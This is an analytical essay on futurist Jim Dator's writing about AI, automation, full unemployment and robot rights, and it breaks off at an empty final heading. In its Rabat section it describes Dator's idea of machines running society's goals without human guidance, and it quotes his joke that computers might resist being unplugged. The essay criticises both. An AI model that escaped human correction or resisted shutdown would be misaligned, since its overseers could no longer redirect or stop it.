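# Jim Dator on Robots, Artificial Intelligence and Posthuman Futures

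## Who is Jim Dator, and what does he mean by a "transformation" future?

Jim Dator (born 1933) is an American political scientist and one of the founders of futures studies, the academic field that examines how people imagine the future and helps governments, companies and communities plan with several possible futures in mind. He taught at Rikkyo University in Tokyo for six years, and at Virginia Tech he introduced what many regard as the first undergraduate course on the future, according to Flux Hawaii's *The Man of Futures*. He moved to the University of Hawaii in 1969. The state legislature established the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies there in 1971, and Dator directed it for about four decades. He is also a former president of the World Futures Studies Federation. The federation's purpose, as he describes it in his 2024 commentary *Riding the Waves That Exist Now*, was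 to give people from communist, capitalist and "Third World" countries a safe place to discuss the future. Now professor emeritus, he has continued to write into his nineties. His short tribute to the futurist Ted Gordon appeared on The Millennium Project's page *Jim Dator* on 30 June 2025. News outlets had carried no obituary of Dator by early December 2026.

Jim Dator has included intelligent machines in his work from the start. He sorts all of people's images of the future into four kinds. In one, which he calls transformation, robotics, artificial intelligence and related technologies turn human beings into something else. How seriously to take that image depends on how he arrived at the four kinds and what he thinks people can learn from a scenario.

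### From one future to four

In *Commentary on Future of Work*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Dator says that a 1964 memo to US President Lyndon Johnson drew him into the field. The memo came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which described three upheavals, in automation (which it called "cybernation"), nuclear weapons and human rights. The committee wrote mostly about automation, which it thought might end the central place of work in human life. Dator read the memo while teaching in Japan, and writes that it influenced his research "forever".

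In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), the fullest statement of his method, Dator recalls that he began with a "positivistic" outlook. At that stage he still believed that good data and scientific models would reveal the one true future. But the writers he read disagreed about the future. Some foresaw a rich "post-industrial" society built on new technology. Others, just as convincing, foresaw overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution. Some ignored both and concentrated on settling space, and a few cheerfully described a world in which automation had eliminated jobs and humans might live beside engineered, artificially intelligent beings. Each forecast made sense to him once he granted its premises and data, and he found no way to tell which were true.

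Dator concluded that nobody can accurately predict anything except very narrow matters in the very near term, but that futurists can study *images* of the future, the pictures of what is coming that people already hold and act on. He collected these images from corporate and government plans, the implications of laws, the closing chapters of books, science fiction, opinion polls, and the talk of his students and audiences. After trying many ways of organizing them, he settled on four groups. He calls the groups generic because the images within each share theories, methods and data, while the groups differ in their whole idea of how the world works. He leaves out two sorts of image: the "flat" future of societies that hardly changed, and the belief that the future lies in God's hands. The paper gives no counts and reports no test of whether a second person sorting the same material would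 end up with the same four groups.

*Continued growth* is the official view of all modern governments, schools and organizations. In this view, the purpose of public life is to keep the economy growing and changing forever, and to develop the people and technologies needed to do so.

*Collapse* covers a breakdown from any cause that ends in extinction or a "lower" stage of development. Dator insists that it is not a worst case, because some people would welcome the end of the economic rat race and every disaster benefits someone.

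*Discipline* is the future favored by people who think growth is undesirable or unsustainable. They would organize society around survival, fair distribution and a set of fundamental values, whether natural, religious, political or cultural.

Dator's *transformation* future is based on the power of technology. He lists robotics, artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, teleportation, space settlement and the rise of a "dream society", his term for what follows the information society, when make-believe displaces science-based knowledge. He does not rank these by feasibility. In this future all life changes, and humanity passes from its present form into a "posthuman" one on "an entirely artificial Earth", as part of the spread of intelligent life into the solar system and eventually beyond it.

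Dator says this kind of future "anticipates and welcomes" the change. He is describing what people who hold this image of the future expect and want, and the definition alone doesn't commit him to expecting or wanting the change himself.

### Are the four equally likely?

Under Dator's rules, none of the four futures is good or bad in itself, so there is no best or worst case. He writes that in the long run all four "have equal probabilities of happening", and he calls this point very important.

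He gives no argument for this claim, but his long experience with audiences supports something close to it. When asked about the future, most people simply extend the present. In good times they will not plan for bad ones, and when things are falling apart they ridicule any bright prospect. For most of his career, clients refused to discuss collapse. After the 2008 financial crisis, collapse became nearly the new official view for some. If people's sense of what is likely depends this much on the mood of the year, a facilitator has good reason to give all four futures equal time and sincerity.

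But giving the four kinds of future equal time in a meeting doesn't make them equally likely. Not knowing which will happen doesn't make each 25% likely either, because that figure depends on how the futures are categorized. In one exercise, Dator uses five scenarios, two of them varieties of growth. Transformation has a 25% chance if the four kinds are equally likely, but only 20% if the five scenarios are, while growth rises from 25% to 40%. Dator also admits that the kinds overlap at the edges, and he never says how long the long run is.

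He does not follow the rule himself. From 1974 to 1976 he worked in Canada on a campaign to turn a society of consumers into one of "conservers". Forty years later, according to The Tyee's *What 1970s Can Teach Us About Inventing New Economy* (2014), he still suspected that a shift of this kind was inevitable. He described a life with "a lot more manual labor", more discipline, more meaning and less freedom. This is the discipline future, which is nearly the opposite of a world where machines do the work. The Tyee also quotes him as saying that futurists can examine the available information and "decide what scenarios seem most likely", which the 2009 paper rules out.

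The transformation scenario is better read as a description of how people would live if these technologies did what their enthusiasts expect, not as a one-in-four forecast of posthuman life. Dator's own expectations for artificial intelligence are clearer in other texts. In his commentary on work, he lists automation and AI as one of five processes "already well under way", along with climate change, demographic change, the end of economic globalization and the rise of dream societies. He argues that any serious discussion of any human activity has to consider all five. That makes AI a force in every future, including growth and collapse. In the same essay he calls himself optimistic, partly because he hopes AI and machine-augmented humans could help solve problems that seem to leave "mere humanity" helpless.

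### Living in the scenario

Dator built the four futures for use in workshops. They form the fourth of seven steps, after discussions of the group's past, its present and the changes likely to affect it over the next 20 to 50 years. The scenarios are meant to loosen participants' assumptions before they describe the future they would prefer, which is the purpose of the whole process. Participants then decide what to do now to work toward that future, and set up a permanent unit to keep looking ahead.

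The shortest version comes from his classes on the future of space exploration at the International Space University in Strasbourg. Dator divides the students at random into five groups and gives each a brief text describing a different future. In the first, the United States dominates the world by military force. In the second, global corporations are the real rulers of a rich world with a huge underclass. The third describes a long depression in which the wealthy live in walled cities, and the fourth describes a loose network of small, self-sufficient communities. The fifth, which he calls "Future five," describes transformation.

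In Future five, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the "work". Humans are "just one intelligence among many others", but the only one with "feelings" or a "soul". They are distinguished by a marginal kind of rationality combined with a great deal of emotion and intuition. Industry and farming that relied heavily on energy, resources, labour and capital are gone, and self-governing nanotechnologies produce things endlessly and without effort. Earlier political and economic systems are no longer major forces, though some old-fashioned groups keep them alive in remembrance of the past.

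That is nearly the whole text. Dator does not explain how the world got there, who designed the beings, or what happens if they and the humans want different things. He also reserves feelings for humans in half a sentence, though much of the debate about robot rights depends on whether robots can feel. The text does not mention space, the topic of the class, so the students have to work that part out themselves.

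The groups then answer a fixed set of questions:

- What will most people be doing in this world?
- Which of today's economic, environmental and other problems will be gone or minor, and what new ones will people worry about?
- How probable is this future?
- How close is it to the future you would prefer?
- What five things should be done now to move towards its desirable parts, and what five to prevent the undesirable ones?

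The third question is hard to reconcile with the rule that all four kinds are equally probable. The instructions cause a bigger difficulty. Participants must suspend disbelief, must not argue over whether the future will happen or whether they like it, and must dwell on its negative side only to understand it and find a positive response. "Love it, because you can't leave it," Dator tells them. At the end the organizer points out, if it is the case, that most groups found a way to live successfully in their future, and says this helps demonstrate that there are no worst cases. But the groups had been told to find such a way. The exercise can show that people are inventive when asked to be, but not that every future is liveable. Dator's own definition of collapse includes the extinction of all humans, which no group could live through.

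The most elaborate version took place in Honolulu in August 2006, as the opening day of a state planning project called Hawaii 2050. Jake Dunagan and Stuart Candy, of Dator's center, led the design, which turned four large rooms into the four futures with sounds, artifacts and actors playing people of the time. More than 500 people (530 according to The Tyee) went in without preparation and spent 45 minutes in each of two completely different futures. In the transformation room, actors in white lab coats presented a "Mind Body Enhancement Depot", which turned people into highly functioning cyborgs. The room showed technology changing visitors' own bodies, whereas the Strasbourg text describes a population of separate artificial beings. Dator's definition covers both, though they raise quite different worries.

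The Tyee reports that people responded to the event with calls for a drastic cut in tourism and even for secession from the United States. It also reports Dator's claim that the event frightened those in power. State leaders later reduced his part in the 2050 plan and left his conclusions out of the final report. The reactions in that account all concern Hawaii's economy and sovereignty, not cyborgs.

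### Where the danger from machines went

The reading list at the end of the 2009 paper is arranged by future. Under transformation, Dator lists *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with their machines, along with James Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg*, Gregory Stock's *Redesigning Humans* and Joel Garreau's *Radical Evolution*. He puts the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" under collapse, next to books on peak oil and failed societies, even though it concerns the technologies that define transformation. Joy warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. Dator also lists *Our Final Hour* under collapse, in which the astronomer Martin Rees warns of disasters from error and terror as well as environmental ones.

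This is reasonable by Dator's logic, since he sorts images by how they end and Joy's ends badly. But a group that studies only transformation will mostly learn about the technology from people who look forward to it, even though Garreau's subtitle includes "peril" as well as promise. A group that studies only collapse may not encounter the technology at all, because the causes Dator names in his description of collapse are economic failure, resource shortage, moral and ideological decline, invasion, meteors, storms, climate change and pandemics, but not machines. Neither group covers the possibility that the same invention might lead to either outcome, depending on how people build and control it.

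### From the legislature to the tsunami

The scheme took shape over about two decades. Dator's first publication on the future appeared in shortened form in *The Futurist* in August 1967, as "Valuelessness and the Plastic Personality". His original title had included the phrase "Cybernetic, Post-Money, Situational Ethics Society". In January 1970 he addressed a joint session of the Hawaii legislature. He recalls telling members that the only attainable response to automation and AI was full unemployment, an economy that no longer needs human labour, and that the greenhouse effect was just as urgent. This recollection may be unreliable, because he wrote it more than fifty years later, in an essay that also lists Albert Einstein, who died in 1955, as a contributor to the 1964 memo. If it is accurate, he was linking intelligent machines with environmental limits well before he assigned them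 to separate futures.

Hawaii was receptive to such talk. In 1969, Governor John Burns authorized a committee to convene a conference on the state in the year 2000, according to *Orienting Hawaii to the Future*, a 1972 chapter that Dator reprinted in 2019. The conference met in August 1970. According to the Star-Bulletin (1999), a Honolulu newspaper, it drew praise from around the world as an experiment in "anticipatory democracy", influenced legislation for years and made Dator well known. The newspaper found that by 1999 legislators no longer thought past the end of the session.

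After the 1970 address, the center's *Publications* list gives "My World — and Welcome to It!" (1973), "De-Colonizing the Future" (1975) and "Loose Connections: a Vision of a Transformational Society" (1983). The last title already contains the name Dator gives his fourth future in 2009. Other writers were using the scheme by 1988, when Metafuture's *The Futures of Culture* credited Dator's alternative futures and began with continued growth.

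The best early source for Dator's own view of transformation, as opposed to his description of other people's, is a speech he gave to the World Futures Studies Federation in Turku, Finland, in August 1993, printed as *Dogs don't bark at parked cars*. He had been using an image he called "surfing the tsunamis of change", in which people picnic on a beach with their backs to the sea, quarrelling about who forgot the chicken, while several huge waves come in. In Dator's view, it is too late to avoid the waves and foolish to ignore them, so people should turn round, study them and ride them.

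One of those waves was the merging of electronics with biology. He told the audience that from it "we will have" artificial intelligence and artificial life, if they did not exist already, along with disputes over robots' legal rights and whether your son may marry one. He presented this as what would happen, rather than as one of four equal possibilities. He described humans as nature "thinking back on herself", but only "the first hint" of self-conscious nature, and said their destiny and duty has been to produce something better at it. He left open whether humans would then retire from the scene, become pets for robots, or go into space with robots, cyborgs and post-*Homo sapiens*. His example of machine intelligence was RACTER, a program he quoted at length, which produced grammatical nonsense about assassins and rotten sailboats.

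The speech also has a darker argument, which Dator built on the work of the scholar Susantha Goonatilake. For most of history, technology changed fastest, culture changed slowly and human genes hardly changed at all. Genetic engineering would let genes change as fast as machines do, perhaps just in time to cope with a warming climate. Culture would then change slowest, and Dator thought it "highly unlikely" that existing cultures could keep up. He said the more probable result was violent conflict between cultures, leading to the extinction of all human life. He then accused himself of being frightened by his own shadow, and moved on to artificial intelligence and the destiny of the species. Within a few lines he both forecast extinction and hoped for worthy successors, but he did not say how humans might avoid extinction for long enough to produce them.

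Dator was still using the wave image in 2024, when the Olympic surfers in Tahiti had to ride whatever waves came. By then his waves included "astounding artificial intelligence", rising seas and extreme heat, and he was urging readers to be the first in their neighbourhood "to become a cyborg and marry an artilect" (an artificial intellect). He had also become less ambitious about his method. In 2009 the point of a workshop was to choose a preferred future and start moving towards it. In 2024 he wrote that he had abandoned the idea that anyone can create preferred futures "for everyone" because it was probably hubristic. He thought it was too late to stop the waves, though people might have managed it if they had begun sixty years earlier.

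## What would people do, and who would decide, if machines did most of the work?

Dator answers both questions most directly in *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, a talk he gave at the National Library of Morocco in Rabat on 13 July 2016. He said that machines would soon leave people with little work to do, and that societies should make this their goal instead of fighting it. People would still decide what society is for, but machines might handle the rest.

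### The argument in Rabat

The argument has five steps:

1. Machines already do physical work that once needed people, animals, wind or running water.
2. Artificial intelligence increasingly makes decisions as well, and makes them faster, more fairly and more patiently than people do.
3. "Very soon", therefore, the world will not need much human labour of either kind, and may not be able to allow it.
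4. Full employment is then impossible, so society should aim for "Full UNemployment".
5. Schools should teach people to "live, play, and pray together" without jobs.

The argument depends mostly on step three. Dator treats it as settled unless people decide against it or society and the environment collapse first, even though he introduces the talk as a look at one part of one of four futures. He gives no figures for how much labour machines had replaced by 2016 or how fast they would replace the rest. He does point to the vast numbers of people who are already poor and without purpose because they have no hope of a job. Their misery shows that unemployment hurts people under present rules, but not that machines caused it, since people lack jobs for many reasons, including wars and recessions.

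Step two also needs more support than he gives it. A program that applies one rule to everybody is consistent, but if the rule is bad, it will still treat people unfairly.

Dator bases the five steps on an account of the past. For tens of thousands of years, he says, hunter-gatherers lived among abundant natural resources and thrived on very little labour. Farming and then industry destroyed nature's ability to provide, so most people had to work harder and harder. Humans have now altered the planet so much that they may not be "smart enough or diligent enough" to run it by themselves. With automation, they could return to abundance. In this account, jobs are fairly recent and could be temporary, which helps explain why he is so calm about losing them. He wrongly says *Homo sapiens* emerged about 15,000 years ago, when the species is roughly 300,000 years old. The mistake doesn't weaken his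 case, since the correction only lengthens the part of human history without jobs.

### Income without jobs

Dator said almost nothing in Rabat about how people without wages would get food and housing. He said more in *Left to Our Own Devices* (2016), an interview with Noe Tanigawa for Hawaii Public Radio. The station's page gives 28 January 2016 as the date they met, but Dator discusses the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, so at least part of the conversation must have taken place shortly before the page was published on 30 December.

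In the future they discussed, only 5 to 10 percent of the population would need to work. Everyone else could take up sport, art or video games, and might give more thought to improving society. Dator told Tanigawa that the economy had already cut the link between work and access to goods, so people without jobs should still have access to them. As evidence, he said that when automation began to displace workers in the 1960s and 1970s, credit cards let people keep buying overproduced goods that they could not afford on their pay. He took maxed-out cards and repeated bankruptcies as proof that "the financial system has no clothes".

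This argument is partly right, because a company that replaces its workers also removes some business's customers. But credit card debt is a loan, and lenders expect people to repay it from income, which for most people means wages. Heavy card debt may show that people's pay doesn't cover what they buy, but it hardly shows that income no longer depends on work. If income didn't depend on work, losing a job would be less frightening.

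Dator called experiments with a basic income, such as one then under way in Finland, steps in the right direction. He accepted that some recipients would buy drugs while others would invest. He did not explain, in the interview or in Rabat, who would pay for such an income or who would own the machines.

This is a serious gap, because automation can make goods cheap without giving anyone a right to them. The owners of the machines might supply everybody, or they might produce only for one another. Their need for customers gives them some reason to share, but each company does best if it cuts its own wage bill while others keep paying theirs. Dator made nearly the same point when he told Tanigawa that, the way the economy works now, "it simply makes economic sense" not to have people work. So abundance for all would need some change in taxes, ownership or both. He told the Rabat audience that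 the whole "political-economic system" needs reinventing, but he offered no design. The comparison with hunter-gatherers makes the problem look easier than it is, because foragers took their food directly from the land, whereas people on a basic income would depend on whoever controlled the payments.

He also told Tanigawa that this world would have far fewer people, possibly about two billion, a fifth of the ten billion that most forecasts predict. He said he did not have Hawaii before European contact in mind, because that society had to organize itself tightly to support a fairly large population. By his reasoning, then, the easy life depends on a small population as well as on machines. He did not say how the population would fall so far, and if it doesn't, the future may look more like old Hawaii than like the world of the hunter-gatherers.

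Dator made the disappearance of jobs a goal, even though he thought it was happening anyway, because societies could still choose how it happened. They could plan for it and support the people who lose out, or carry on "throwing people out of work" and taking their pensions. He saw the votes of 2016 as a revolt against the second course by people who wanted somebody to bring back jobs that "are not coming back". He expected "a very bloody transition" without a deliberate change.

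### More than fifty years of "soon"

Dator remembers proposing full unemployment and raising the greenhouse effect in an address to the Hawaii legislature in January 1970. The text of the address in the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (1970) does not contain the phrase "full unemployment" or mention the greenhouse effect. He did warn about carbon dioxide, but as one of several gases that might suffocate people.

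Dator told the legislators that work was fast becoming a privilege instead of an obligation, and that only a very small part of the population would be "allowed" to do it. He said factories had found that automation eliminated buyers as well as workers. He asked how society would distribute goods once virtually nobody had a job, and called this "our basic economic difficulty now", but he did not solve it. He thought replacing manual labour was the easy part, and that the next generation of computers would think, create and repair themselves, and would "soon" do anything a person could do, only better.

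The audience hoped instead for full employment. Glenn Paige, a political scientist who spoke after Dator, reported that it came up "over and over again" when 30 of the legislators answered a questionnaire about Hawaii in the year 2000. He observed that they had not yet decided whether computers would do everything.

According to The New York Review of Books, a US commission on automation reported in 1966, just as the economy was approaching full employment, and the fear of machines replacing workers died down. The fear returned in the early 1980s, when 11 million Americans were out of work.

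Dator kept predicting widespread joblessness through good years and bad. In a speech in Washington in May 1994, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, he said that communication technologies would leave most people unable to get a job, "even if they want one". They would then have to find another purpose in life, probably looking after the environment. According to the same database, he said in Kuala Lumpur the following January that society would never again need so many people working.

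The HRCFS list of Dator's publications includes "Hawaii in 100 Years: Robots and Wealthy Outsiders" (1988), which his center reissued in 1995; "A Labor of Love of Labor" (1996); and "From Leisure to Work to Dreams To...?" (2010). The last title follows the order of his history of work, from the leisure of foragers to the jobs of farming and industry, and then to the "dream society" he expects next.

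The 1994 forecast is the easiest to check, because the unemployment rate counts people who want a job and cannot find one. Since 1994, US unemployment has risen in recessions and fallen afterwards, and even at its worst, most Americans who wanted a job had one. Ten years after Dator said "very soon" in Rabat, there is no sign of an economy in which only one person in ten works. But unemployment rates reflect what employers have done so far, and machines may be able to do much more than employers have yet used them for.

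In his commentary on the future of work, Dator responds to the futurist Richard Yonck's point that people have often lamented the end of work when work was only changing. Dator answers that each step has needed "fewer and fewer people working", in mental as well as manual jobs, and has caused far more pain than necessary. The claim about pain is hard to dispute, and it gives governments a reason to plan even if jobs never run out. The claim that fewer people are needed fits farming well, but many of those who left the farms found other work, and Dator gives no figures for the economy as a whole.

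Dator makes a better argument in his 1970 speech. Earlier machines replaced muscle, and people could move into work that needed thought. If machines also think, and do it better than people, there may be no other kind of work for people to move into, even if every earlier alarm about automation was false.

He is much worse at predicting when changes will happen than which way they will go. In *Futures studies as applied knowledge* (1996), first written in 1993, he did not expect campus-based higher education to survive even the 1990s. In 1970 he passed on to the legislators what he described as a simple mathematical projection that people would "literally squeeze ourselves to death" on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

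### Goals for people, execution for machines

In Rabat, Dator gave people one political task in the automated world, "to set the basic goals and guidelines for society". Machines might then work out what the goals mean and carry them out "without further human guidance", because it may be too dangerous to let "selfish, lazy, error-prone humans" interfere with routine automated decisions.

This is sensible for decisions that really are routine. Passengers can have useful opinions about how often trains should run, but they shouldn't operate the brakes. If Dator means only this, he is describing how large organizations already work, with a board setting policy and staff carrying it out.

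But working out what a goal means is rarely routine. In his 1970 address, for example, Dator complained that drunk-driving laws apply one average limit to everyone, though the amount of alcohol that makes someone drunk depends on their body, their health, how tired they are and what they have eaten. He thought computers would make it possible to fit the law to each person, as tribes once did. Nearly every voter wants drunk drivers off the road, but somebody still has to decide how impaired is too impaired, and how many sober drivers the police may wrongly stop in order to catch one drunk. Voters who share the goal can disagree about both questions, so a machine that settles them is making political choices.

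The people who set the goals are the same selfish, lazy and error-prone people whom Dator wants to keep away from the controls. If they choose bad goals, or state good ones badly, they will find out only when they see the results. Unless they can then change course, setting the goals gives them very little control.

Dator's other work contains a remedy. In 1970 he told the legislators to keep their long-term goals flexible and to treat laws as experiments. In the 1996 paper, he wrote that people's actions influence the future, but "seldom ever as intended", that foresight must be a continuing process, and that futurists must constantly relearn "what 'better' might be". This requires people who can see what the machines are doing, stop them and redirect them, but in Rabat he was ready to do without such further guidance. He also could not assume that the machines would allow it. In 1970 he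 joked that the next computers might "put the plug back in, and slap your hand", so anyone hoping to pull the plug should start now.

On who should choose the goals, the 1996 paper is clear that everyone with a stake in a future must help determine it, including marginalized people and "even the youngest of people". Dator was less confident that this would happen. In a 1991 presentation to the World Futures Studies Federation, also recorded by Elon University, he said he was certain that communication technologies would concentrate power among the few who already had it unless people designed them to do otherwise. Even then, he thought, they might strengthen the powerful, and he wondered whether to call the result "quantum fascism". Writing for the Association of Professional Futurists (APF), he described the developers, sellers and users of disruptive technologies as the world's "real revolutionaries".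 If so, the companies that build the machines may settle many of society's goals before anyone consults the public.

Full unemployment could weaken the public's position further. Workers can strike, and they pay taxes that governments need. People whose labour nobody needs would still have votes and more time for politics, but less to bargain with.

This would matter less if the machines only completed tasks, such as driving a car to an address the passenger had chosen. But in Dator's plan, they would interpret a society's goals and carry them out unsupervised, so they would be governing it even if people chose the goals.

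Towards the close of the Rabat talk, Dator warned that the same tools could lead to a "Disciplined Society of total electronic surveillance", in which somebody might monitor and manipulate people's thoughts as well as their actions. He asked who would do this and for what ends, but did not answer. He treated it as a different future from the one he hoped for, but the two would need much of the same information. A law that fits each driver's body, for example, works only if the authorities know how tired the driver is and what the driver had for lunch. The two societies would differ in who was allowed to use such records and whether anyone could make them stop.

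Dator ended by reading a poem by Richard Brautigan, which he said expressed "the hope of Transformation". In it, mammals and computers live in "mutually programming harmony", and machines "of loving grace" watch over everyone. Dator's own plan is less mutual than the poem, since people might never get to correct the machines after setting the goals.

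## Could robots have rights, and what would courts do with them?

If machines become as capable as Dator expects, people will probably ask whether the machines are still property. Staff at the Hawaii state courts studied this question in the 1980s, in a program that grew partly out of Dator's work.

### A futures office inside the courts

Inayatullah (1992) writes in *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies* that Hawaii's courts held planning conferences in the 1970s that got stuck on day-to-day matters such as parking. The courts' leaders wanted something more ambitious and began a new planning project in 1979, which led to a futures research unit inside the planning office. Its staff looked for emerging issues, which are developments that few decision makers have noticed but that could later have large effects. They met attorneys and administrators to discuss the rights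 of robots, criminal sentencing in light of "natural brain drugs", the secession of Hawaii and a runaway constitutional convention.

The Hawaii Judiciary's planning handbook, which the court planner Gregory Sugimoto produced in 1981, recommends futures research as a way to make decisions "on the basis of consequence rather than precedence". The handbook is about managing the courts, not ruling on cases. But judges decide cases largely by precedent, and Inayatullah, who worked in the unit, thought the clash between the two ways of thinking was its most serious problem.

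Dator was involved from the university side. In the handbook, the courts' administrative director, Lester Cingcade, describes futures research as a joint effort with the University of Hawaii's law school and its political science department, where Dator taught. Cingcade (1983) also described the program in *Future of the Judiciary*, in a volume of conference proceedings that Dator edited with Clement Bezold. The Hawai'i Research Center for Futures Studies (2006) told the state legislature that it had created "judicial foresight", the use of futures studies in running courts, with the Institute for Alternative Futures, a consulting firm in Virginia. It dated this work to its dealings with the Hawaii courts from the 1970s onward, and said it had since worked directly with ten other state court systems. Dator directed the center, so its account is not independent, but Cingcade's description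 supports the main point that Dator helped create the setting in which people studied robot rights. Neither Cingcade nor the center credits him with choosing the subject.

The long-range work ended after power shifted within the courts, and the researchers had to turn to trends such as rising caseloads, which helped administrators justify their budgets. Inayatullah partly blames the futurists, who wrote in the language of social science instead of rules and statutes. But he and a colleague, Phil McNally, kept returning to robots.

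### The case McNally and Inayatullah made

In *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, a 1988 article in the journal *Futures*, McNally and Inayatullah say there is a "strong possibility" that robots will have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. They thank the courts for the time to write the article and add that the courts do not necessarily share their views.

McNally and Inayatullah begin their case with the history of rights. They quote the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who proposed legal rights for trees and rivers in 1972 and observed that each extension of rights to a new kind of holder had seemed "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. People in power once regarded slaves, women, children, foreigners and other races as unfit to hold rights. McNally and Inayatullah think robots are now in the same position.

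The extension of rights to slaves and women is a good reason not to dismiss robot rights just because the idea sounds absurd, but it is a much weaker reason to expect robots to be next. Slaves and women were human beings who could suffer and speak for themselves, and their opponents denied them rights based on false claims about what they were like, whereas the claim that a robot feels nothing may be true. This history also covers only those who gained rights and leaves out everything that never did.

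McNally and Inayatullah then argue that only some cultures reserve moral standing for humans. The Indian philosopher P.R. Sarkar held that everything has mind, with humans having the most, followed by animals, plants and rocks, and he expected technology to carry mind one day. Buddhists, as McNally and Inayatullah describe them, see everything as persons, not things. They also draw on the legal writer Clarence Morris, who contrasted the Chinese ideal of harmony with nature with Western ideas about law, and who wanted guardians to represent nature in court as they represent children. For the American Indian view they rely on Jamake Highwater, a poor choice because the activist Hank Adams and the columnist Jack Anderson had publicly challenged his claim to Native ancestry in 1984.

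These traditions show that the line between humans and everything else is not obvious to everyone. But if mind is in everything, the argument gives robots no more claim to rights than any other object. The traditions also don't lead easily to rights, which are claims that one party can enforce against another. Highwater himself says that Indians do not recognize the individual in the way that Western law does. McNally and Inayatullah accept some of this, saying that robots should not have the same rights as humans and that the Buddha did not develop any rights for robots.

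Their evidence that machines might count as alive comes mostly from the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who reported in 1981 that machines pass six tests of life: metabolism, movement, reproduction, individuality, intelligence and a natural composition. It is hard to see how any machine could have a natural composition. They also expected computers made from living bacteria by the early 1990s, but today's AI still runs on silicon.

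McNally and Inayatullah are more convincing on how people's perceptions might change. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by picking out key phrases and turning them into encouraging replies. He was shocked that users became emotionally involved with it and believed it understood them. McNally and Inayatullah expect this to happen on a much larger scale once robots are in people's homes, looking after children and keeping adults company. They imagine a girl who loses her robot to a malfunction and may decide, when she grows up, that it was part of her life in the way her family and pets were.

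This is a reasonable forecast, because legislators respond to what voters feel, but it is a poor reason for giving robots rights, since ELIZA's users were wrong. The article does not distinguish the forecast from the justification. Robots could get rights because people mistakenly think they can suffer, or be denied rights even though they do suffer.

### How rights would arrive

McNally and Inayatullah use Stone's definition of a legal right holder, under which the holder can bring a legal action, the court must take injury to the holder into account, and any remedy must benefit the holder. A slave has no rights in this sense if his owner sues the man who beat him and collects the damages, but he does if he can sue for his own pain and keep the money. A guardian could sue on a robot's behalf, as guardians do for children, so the robot would not need to understand the case.

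To explain how robots might reach that point, McNally and Inayatullah borrow a theory from the political scientist Neal Milner, who studied the rights of children, women and disabled people. People first come to see the group as rational. An ideology then justifies the new image, the institutions that control the group begin to change, and supporters form networks with lawyers. The group gets legal representation, which later becomes routine, and finally the government represents the group's interests. They expect the first step to be the hardest for robots.

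They expect robots to gain rights "only insofar as" this strengthens the capitalist system, most likely in a crisis when the law has become unpredictable. They call this unfortunate. The prediction is unusual for advocates, and it is hard to reconcile with their hope that robot rights will teach people to respect all of nature. If companies secure rights for robots out of self-interest, there is little reason to expect natural things such as rivers to benefit too.

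In one of their legal examples of how it might happen, a robot guard shoots an intruder. As long as the law treats the robot as a complex machine, this is a product liability case, and the manufacturer, importer, retailer, repairer and inspector may all have to pay. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to argue that the robot is alive. It will say that the robot has reprogrammed itself since leaving the factory, or that the owner has reprogrammed it, and that the robot should pay. But the robot has no money, so the injured party seeks payment from whichever of the others can afford it.

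Lehman-Wilzig had suggested that a court could also treat a robot as a dangerous animal, a slave, a child, a person of diminished capacity, or an agent acting on someone's instructions. McNally and Inayatullah think slavery is the most likely, given how people have treated one another. They find the comparison with a child more useful, because a robot may have great brain power but little wisdom. In all of these cases, it is unclear how a court should punish a robot. It could hand the robot to the victim, reprogram it or destroy it. McNally and Inayatullah would not be surprised to see "right to life groups for robots" in the 21st century.

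### Ridicule and readers

McNally and Inayatullah wrote that they faced "constant ridicule". Government officials doubted the credibility of an agency that paid for research on robot rights. Other futurists assumed the two had overlooked the jobs robots would destroy. Ten years later, in *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) called their work the most ridiculed thing he had written. The futurist Hazel Henderson agreed to join an online discussion group provided nobody brought up robot rights. Colleagues in Pakistan told him that they had no human rights themselves, yet he was worrying about robots.

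He wondered whether the mockery bore out Dator's maxim that the only useful comments about the future are ridiculous ones. The maxim is a helpful warning against timid forecasts, but many ridiculous comments are useless too. Inayatullah offers a better answer to the Pakistani objection. He still expected robots to have legal rights, but wrote that his real subject was "the future of power" and that the article's main purpose had been to show that rights are conventions people can change. If so, the argument helps Pakistanis at least as much as robots.

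*The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces the idea of robot rights before 1988 through the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote about "the civil rights of robots" in 1964, and three writers on law. The first of the three was Lehman-Wilzig, in 1981. The attorney Marshal Willick argued in *AI Magazine* in 1983 that courts would come to recognize computers as persons, and the lawyer Robert Freitas raised "robot liberation" in *Student Lawyer* in 1985. McNally and Inayatullah quoted Lehman-Wilzig at great length, and much of their legal analysis is his. Their own contribution was mainly the non-Western material and the theory of how rights emerge.

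Harris counted 82 citations of the 1988 article, about as many as Lehman-Wilzig had. A 1992 essay by the law professor Lawrence Solum, who cited none of these earlier writers, had 628. Harris suspects that Solum was cited more partly because he worked at a law school and published in a mainstream law review. In *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*, Sudia (2001) used the 1988 article to develop a legal blueprint for artificial intellects that surpass humans, and others cited it when writing about characters in the video game *The Sims*. Scholars writing about robot rights also cited it from 2010 onward.

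### What Dator himself has said

Dator knew the article, but none of this shows whether he agreed with it. Harris notes that Dator cited it in 1990, in a review of recent work on future developments that discussed artificial life and AI rights, and that he continued to cite it. The HRCFS archive also lists two of his essays under the heading "AI Robots": "Selling Chips to Robots" (1990) and "On the Rights and Rites of Humans and Artilects" (2008). The titles show a long interest in the subject but not what he argued.

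In Turku, Dator predicted quarrels over robot rights but left open whether robots deserve them. His 2024 advice to marry an artilect goes further. He was partly joking, but marriage requires consent, so a spouse needs a much fuller legal standing than a river or a company has. The advice is also hard to reconcile with "Future five", his classroom scenario in which only humans have feelings. If artilects had no feelings, their moral claim to rights would be weak.

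### Machines on the bench

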